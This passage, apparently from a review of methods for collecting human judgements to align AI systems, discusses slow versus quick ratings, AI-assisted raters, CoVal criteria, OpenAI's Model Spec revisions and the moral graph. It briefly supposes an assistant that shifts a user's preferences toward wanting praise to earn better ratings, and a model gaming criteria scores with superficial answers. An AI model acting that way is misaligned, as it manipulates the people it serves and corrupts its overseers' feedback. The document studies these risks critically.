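How well real advice turns out also depends on luck. If the baker signs the lease and rents then fall, reckless advice will look wise in hindsight. Averaging over many simulated futures would reduce this problem, as long as the simulation has roughly the right odds. A harder problem is that Liang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the shopper's preferences are fixed. An assistant that gradually taught the baker to want praise could still earn high ratings in hindsight, because she would judge the outcome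 by her new preferences.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Considered judgements take a long time to collect, so Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones from both. They asked people to judge political claims and rough numerical estimates under different time limits. Both tasks have correct answers, so researchers can check whether the extra time made people more accurate.

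Suppose people choose the AI's flattering business feedback 60% of the time at a glance and 30% of the time after ten minutes. If the same shift happens with other business plans, a model could learn from a few hundred slow judgements how much to discount compliments, and correct thousands of quick ones. But if someone changes her mind because she looked up local rents, the model would need information about those rents, which neither her quick judgement nor the text of the answer contains.

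Ought, a research organisation that some of the authors belonged to, later studied whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into small ones for others to answer. Blair and colleagues' chatbot is closer to the original idea, because their model predicts the labels people give after reflecting. Hindsight simulation instead predicts the events that would lead someone to reconsider.

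A model trained to predict slow judgements will reproduce any faults in them. If people who think for ten minutes reject a sound first impression, the model will repeat their mistake at a much larger scale. Developers would also need to keep collecting slow judgements, because a new assistant may make mistakes that the old examples didn't contain.

### Help from AI

AI can read a long report faster than a person and point out what to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. This kind of help is relatively safe because a rater told that a summary contradicts its source can check the source.

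Relying on an AI's help is less safe when the rater can't easily check it. Liu and colleagues describe a report on Chinese films that correctly gave one film's takings as 154.46 yi yuan, about $2.1 billion. The AI judge Qwen3-235B took "yi", which means a hundred million, to mean a billion, so it misread the figure as $21.5 billion and called it fabricated. A rater who couldn't read Chinese might have accepted this and marked down an accurate report. Newer models may well avoid this error, but raters most need help with subjects they know little about, where they are also worst at spotting a confident mistake.

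Suggestions can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate, since raters who start from the same suggestion tend to reach similar judgements. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled ambiguous videos with or without AI suggestions. Agreement between raters was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. How well they matched a reference built from six people's labels barely differed (0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without). The reference is a weak standard because it included the labels being tested, but the comparison gives no sign that the extra agreement came from better judgements.

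The decision tree in Ye and colleagues' study could steer people more subtly, because an AI wrote both the questions and the possible answers. One student estimated that the tree covered about 90% of the outputs they would expect. The missing 10% might include the view that someone would have reached on their own. In the poetry part of the study, one participant complained that ideas were "being shoved into my brain".

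A developer can reduce this influence by recording the rater's own judgement before showing any help. The developer can then compare it with the rater's later judgement to see how often raters move towards the AI's suggestion when it is wrong. To measure this directly, the developer could include a few deliberately wrong suggestions and tell the raters about them afterwards.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

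The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in *Thinking Too Much* (1991) that more thought sometimes does harm, although all these methods rely on it being harmless. They had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts at all (0.11).

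In a second experiment, students chose which psychology courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others considered how every piece of information about every course affected them. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons harms people's judgement because they focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumps, and choose on that basis. Rating many attributes, they suggest, does harm because people find something good and something bad about every option, so the options start to look alike. The second explanation would also fit the lawyers whose rubric scores barely separated good drafts from bad ones, although those lawyers were following someone else's list of criteria.

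Experts arguably have no authority over which jam a student likes, and the students who gave reasons may have found out what they really preferred. This objection is harder to make against a later experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which used people's own later opinions. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

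These experiments don't justify trusting first impressions in general. According to a related and better-known theory, people choose better between complicated options after being distracted than after thinking carefully. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested this in a large replication, *On Making the Right Choice*, and found no advantage from distraction. That result weakens the broader case against deliberate thought, but it doesn't overturn the jam experiment, which compared giving reasons with not giving them. Blair and colleagues also cite consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs then reported more stable preferences, although a stable preference can still be mistaken.

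The effect of asking for reasons probably depends a great deal on the kind of judgement. People can taste a jam without knowing why they like it, and the taste is most of what they care about, but the baker has to work out whether a lease is affordable. Asking for reasons seems most likely to help when there is a fact to find, such as the language requirement in the job advert. It seems most likely to do harm when the quality is hard to describe, such as the warmth of a condolence message. A developer who makes raters justify every choice may therefore improve their judgements of business plans but make their judgements of poems worse.

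### Telling a better judgement from a different one

The simplest case is a rater who had a fact wrong. If she believed the rent was 20% of her projected sales and learns that it is 40%, her new judgement is better informed, whichever answer she picks. Developers can measure this kind of improvement by planting known errors in some answers, or by deliberately writing answers of different quality, as Yang and colleagues did.

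Where there is no correct answer, researchers could test guided reflection by randomly assigning raters either to reflect with guidance or to spend the same time rereading the answers, and by collecting a private rating from everyone before and after. Without the rereading group, they can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the extra time. None of the three studies of guided reflection had such a group.

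They could also vary the order of the guidance. Half the raters could read the case for encouragement and then the warning about rent, while the other half read them in reverse order. If the order determines which answer raters choose, the procedure is producing their conclusions, whereas a conclusion that a rater would reach in either order is more likely to be her own. Raters needn't agree with each other for this test to work, because it compares the average effect of the two orders.

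Finally, researchers could check whether the change lasts. A month later, they could show the baker her quick choice and her considered one, without saying which was which, and ask which she would want the company to act on. By then she may no longer remember the discussion or want to please the people who led it. She will also know more about what the lease would have cost her. If people in her position pick the considered choice only about half the time, the company has paid for slower judgements that they don't prefer to their quick ones.

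## Asking for values and criteria instead of verdicts

Even if the baker thinks for an hour before choosing, she gives a verdict on two particular answers, and the developer has to guess what it implies about others. The developer could instead ask her what an answer should do and avoid, then score answers she has never seen against her list. Other people can also read a criterion such as "tell me whether I can afford the rent" and object to it. Asking for criteria works only if people can say what they want and still want it when they see an actual answer.

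### Criteria written by the public

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tried this at OpenAI with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 invented requests on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, they ranked four AI answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative rating meant that an answer should avoid something, and a rating further from zero meant that the person cared more. People could also write and rate their own criteria.

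The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. To score an answer, they add up a contribution from each criterion it meets:

contribution = mean rating × fourth root of the number of raters

They then divide the total by the highest total any answer could achieve. Suppose people had rated these criteria for the baker's request:

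| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her about the rent | +6 | 16 | +12 |
| Praises something in the plan | +3 | 16 | +6 |
| Calls the plan ready for investors | −4 | 16 | −8 |
| Suggests looking for a cheaper street | +10 | 1 | +10 |

Dividing each answer's total by the highest possible total, 28, gives −0.07 for the flattering answer (6 − 8 = −2) and 0.43 for the blunt one (12). An answer that praised the concept and then warned her about the rent would get 0.64. Unlike a choice between two answers, scoring by criteria can therefore give the highest score to an answer that nobody has written yet.

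The fourth root gives a lot of weight to criteria with few raters. In the example, one person's +10 counts for almost as much as an average of +6 from 16 people. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so each of those was rated only by the person who wrote it. Requests had 15.4 criteria on average, and only six were ready-made, so most criteria probably had one rater.

Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If half the raters gave "takes a clear side" +8 and the other half gave it −8, the criterion would average zero and contribute nothing, just as if nobody cared about it.

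Hitzig and colleagues also made a short list for each request, with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. An answer's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. They acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a criterion that the answer should stick to economics and avoid moral commentary, and another that it should assess the effects on gender equality. Of these two, only the criterion about gender equality is in the short list. A developer who used the short list would not know that anyone had wanted the answer to stick to economics.

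### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people (685 returning participants and 297 new ones) to rank answers to 140 of the requests. Each request had three answers. The first was the original crowd's favorite. A language model produced the other two by revising that answer, one to meet up to three more criteria and the other, with the same number of revisions, to be more helpful and clear in general.

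When two answers had different scores, both new and returning participants preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering more often, on 75% of pairs with the full lists and 76% with the short ones.

Disagreement between people explains much of the difference between these results. Suppose a share q of people side with the crowd on each pair. A score that matches the crowd 75% of the time will then match an individual's choice this often:

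0.75 × q + 0.25 × (1 − q)

If we take "a little over 60%" to be 61%, then q, the share of individual choices that match the crowd's ordering, is 0.72. Two people picked at random would then agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). This estimate could be several points off because it treats every pair of answers as equally divisive. Hitzig and colleagues plot the agreement they measured between raters but don't give the number in the text. The estimate suggests that the score predicts a person's choice about as well as another rater's choice would, and that perfect knowledge of the crowd's ordering would predict only about 72% of individual choices.

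The scores did much worse on the original answers, matching the crowd's ordering on 61% of pairs with the full lists and 58% with the short ones. An AI had written those answers to represent different viewpoints, so people's values should have mattered more. The same people had also ranked the answers and supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two results are hard to compare. The original study had only about 17 participants per request, which makes the crowd's ordering less certain. But the original answers had a wider range of scores, and people's preferences are easier to predict when the gap in scores is large, so prediction should have been easier.

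The later result may therefore be partly due to how the researchers made the new answers. If people liked the extra detail that came with rewriting an answer to meet more criteria, the score would predict their choices even if they didn't care about those criteria.

### Whether the criteria are people's real reasons

Participants gave their criteria just after ranking the answers, and people often explain their choices with plausible reasons that had little influence on those choices. Someone who preferred an answer because it was long might rate "cites evidence" highly. The six ready-made criteria may also have suggested reasons that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. The scores did predict the choices of new participants, so the criteria aren't just individual excuses. But if answers that cite evidence are usually longer, "cites evidence" could predict the choices of new participants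 who simply prefer long answers.

Researchers could test whether people's stated criteria are rationalisations by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants for their criteria before they see any answers. If those criteria predicted choices as well as the criteria the other half wrote afterwards, it would be much harder to dismiss stated criteria as rationalisations.

Somebody also has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. One request came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list required an answer to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. An answer probably can't fully do both. The published scores count a GPT-5 answer as meeting both criteria, although it left a blank for the family's own belief and mainly advised kindness.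 A parent with traditional religious views might think that answer is good but strongly reject the criterion about same-sex relationships.

With written criteria, people can at least see the problem. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that someone who objects to a criterion could remove it and check whether the ranking of models changes. A bare preference for one answer doesn't allow this check. They also warn that a model trained to maximise these scores might learn to write long answers that address each criterion only superficially.

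### How public input changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI had already used these participants' rankings and comments to revise its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a reasoning model ranked the four answers to each request according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

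The 80% may overstate how much people support the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so its rankings may have reflected what people tend to like regardless of what the Spec said. Participants also never read the Spec.

OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a model searched the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated search missed.

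According to the news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (LLMBase, 2025), OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change. The October 2025 Model Spec is consistent with this account. It permits a persuasive speech for an election candidate, forbids a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and still restricts erotica (OpenAI, 2025).

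OpenAI had a sensible reason for not following the participants in every case. The participants judged each request on its own, and one tailored letter may look harmless even if a million would not. Any criterion that people write for a single request has the same problem, because nobody asks them what would happen if the assistant applied it everywhere.

But in Coyne's terms, the participants in this exercise supplied evidence and had no authority, since OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final changes reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, had informed some changes, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective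 alignment.

### From verdicts to values in the moral graph

People asked for criteria can still give verdicts. Someone who writes "tell her not to have an abortion" has said what the answer should conclude but not what they care about. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to identify the values behind such verdicts.

They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and sees as part of living well, not just as a means to an end. When picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Intimacy counts as a value under this definition, while the restaurant being open is only a means to having dinner there.

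A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions and discussed how ChatGPT should answer it. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked them to describe a time they had lived by it or a person they admired, and to say what they or that person had paid attention to.

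The chatbot then summarised what it had learned on a "values card", which the participant could correct. The cards can separate values that share a name. One person might use "honesty" to mean qualifying claims to match the evidence, while another might use it to mean speaking from the heart when that feels risky.

The one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full shows this method's appeal and its main weakness. A woman first said that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and mostly concerned about herself. She now thought more about other people's feelings and turned to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs.

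She objected to using the card for people who weren't Christian, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the project was meant to combine people's cards into a guide for a model that many people would use. She eventually agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting it, but the card doesn't contain that condition.

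Klingefjord and colleagues would say that the interview found the value beneath the interviewee's ideological statement. A critic could reply that her original statement *was* her value. She believes that abortion kills someone, and a card about following one's religion leaves that belief out.

### Voting on which value is wiser

To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether one value was wiser than another in a particular context, rather than simply counting how many people held each value. They call a new value wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. For example, participants judged that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity had become wiser about motivating a child, since both aim at a sense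 of achievement.

GPT-4 wrote a short story about a person making each such change, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. They called the resulting network a moral graph and ranked its values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along a chain of links. If people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts toward D's ranking.

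The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop among the links. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and most participants were satisfied with it. Overall, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly relative to two neighbouring ones.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that relevant experience would count for more without anyone having to pick experts. They found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as they added more votes, but fell slightly when they counted direct votes instead. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one question, and having considered an abortion doesn't necessarily make someone wiser about what to advise.

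The votes are weaker evidence than the high satisfaction suggests, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write stories that made each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could probably also make the move from curiosity to discipline look wise, by describing a parent who learned that enthusiasm fades without routine. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could find out by showing half the participants a story with the change reversed. If majorities approved of both directions, the links would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

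It is also unclear how specific the cards are. Participants were as likely to approve of a card written for another question (38.3%) as of one written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean the cards are too general to distinguish between situations, although software had selected cards close in meaning to the participant's own.

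The researchers did not go on to train a model, so they can't tell whether people would prefer answers based on the graph. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which arose about 4% of the time. They also note that the wisest value for a human adviser may not be the wisest for an AI, for example in therapy.

### Whether professed values match concrete choices

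A values card and a highly rated criterion both record what people *say* they care about. Chen and colleagues found that, in the PRISM data, the priorities people stated before talking to an AI were only weakly related to how they scored its answers.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap without using ratings of answers. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as conformity and self-direction. They then chose realistic questions that they considered important in their culture, ranked the values relevant to each, and wrote an answer. About 53% of the time, the questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values relevant to a question the person would rank higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

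A language model had matched the values people chose to the questionnaire's ten categories, and any errors it made would have pulled this figure towards 50%. But people's priorities also changed with the subject:

| Subject | Average weight on conformity | Average weight on self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

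People can reasonably care more about shared rules in a question about law than in one about whom to marry. A developer who asks the baker how much she values independence in general will therefore learn little about what she wants from a particular answer. This supports asking for criteria or values in the context of a request, as both CoVal and the moral graph do.

Yao and colleagues also looked at the reasons PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the written comments, some of which gave several reasons:

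| Reason given | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

People cited their values least often (5.7%) in the quarter of pairs where the two answers expressed the most similar values. The share rose to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the answers' values differed more. Yao and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't reliably indicate whether an answer fits their values.

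That conclusion is probably right, but the 11.4% figure doesn't measure the share of preferences that values caused. Someone may call an answer helpful because it fits her values, and caring about accuracy is itself a value. The comments are also accurate only if people know why they chose an answer.

Asking for values directly is more informative in one respect, because people can give the same verdict for different reasons. In a study by Yao and colleagues, two participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore stressed accuracy, while the one from China stressed public safety and social order. They might disagree about a true story that was likely to cause panic, but we could not predict that from their verdicts alone.

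Yao and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether the answers people wrote matched the values they had ranked. The judge rated the answers consistent with the stated values 95.3% of the time, which fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped each person's top two values. The order therefore made some difference, but most answers were compatible with either order. Participants had also been told to let their ranking guide the answer, so the 95.3% mainly shows that they followed the instructions. It doesn't show that they would prefer an AI answer based on the same ranking.

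### Personal values and what a community expects

When the baker says that feedback should be polite, she may be reporting what she wants or what people around her expect. Yao and colleagues had each participant answer separately from each perspective. The two sets of values were similar but not identical.

Whether to record people's own values or their reports of what their community values depends on what the developer wants to know. Personal values are direct evidence of what someone endorses. Reports about a community can reveal widely recognised expectations, but they may also repeat stereotypes or describe how people used to think. When Yao and colleagues had language models imitate members of each culture, the models' answers were nearly always closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. A developer who used simulated people to save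 money would therefore risk reproducing a culture's reputation rather than its members' own values.

Many rating tasks don't specify which perspective raters should take. If the baker is asked what an assistant *should* do, she might write "be tactful" because her customers and family would expect it, even though she would rather hear the bad news plainly. If a developer then used that criterion to personalise her assistant, it would give her a softer answer than she wants.
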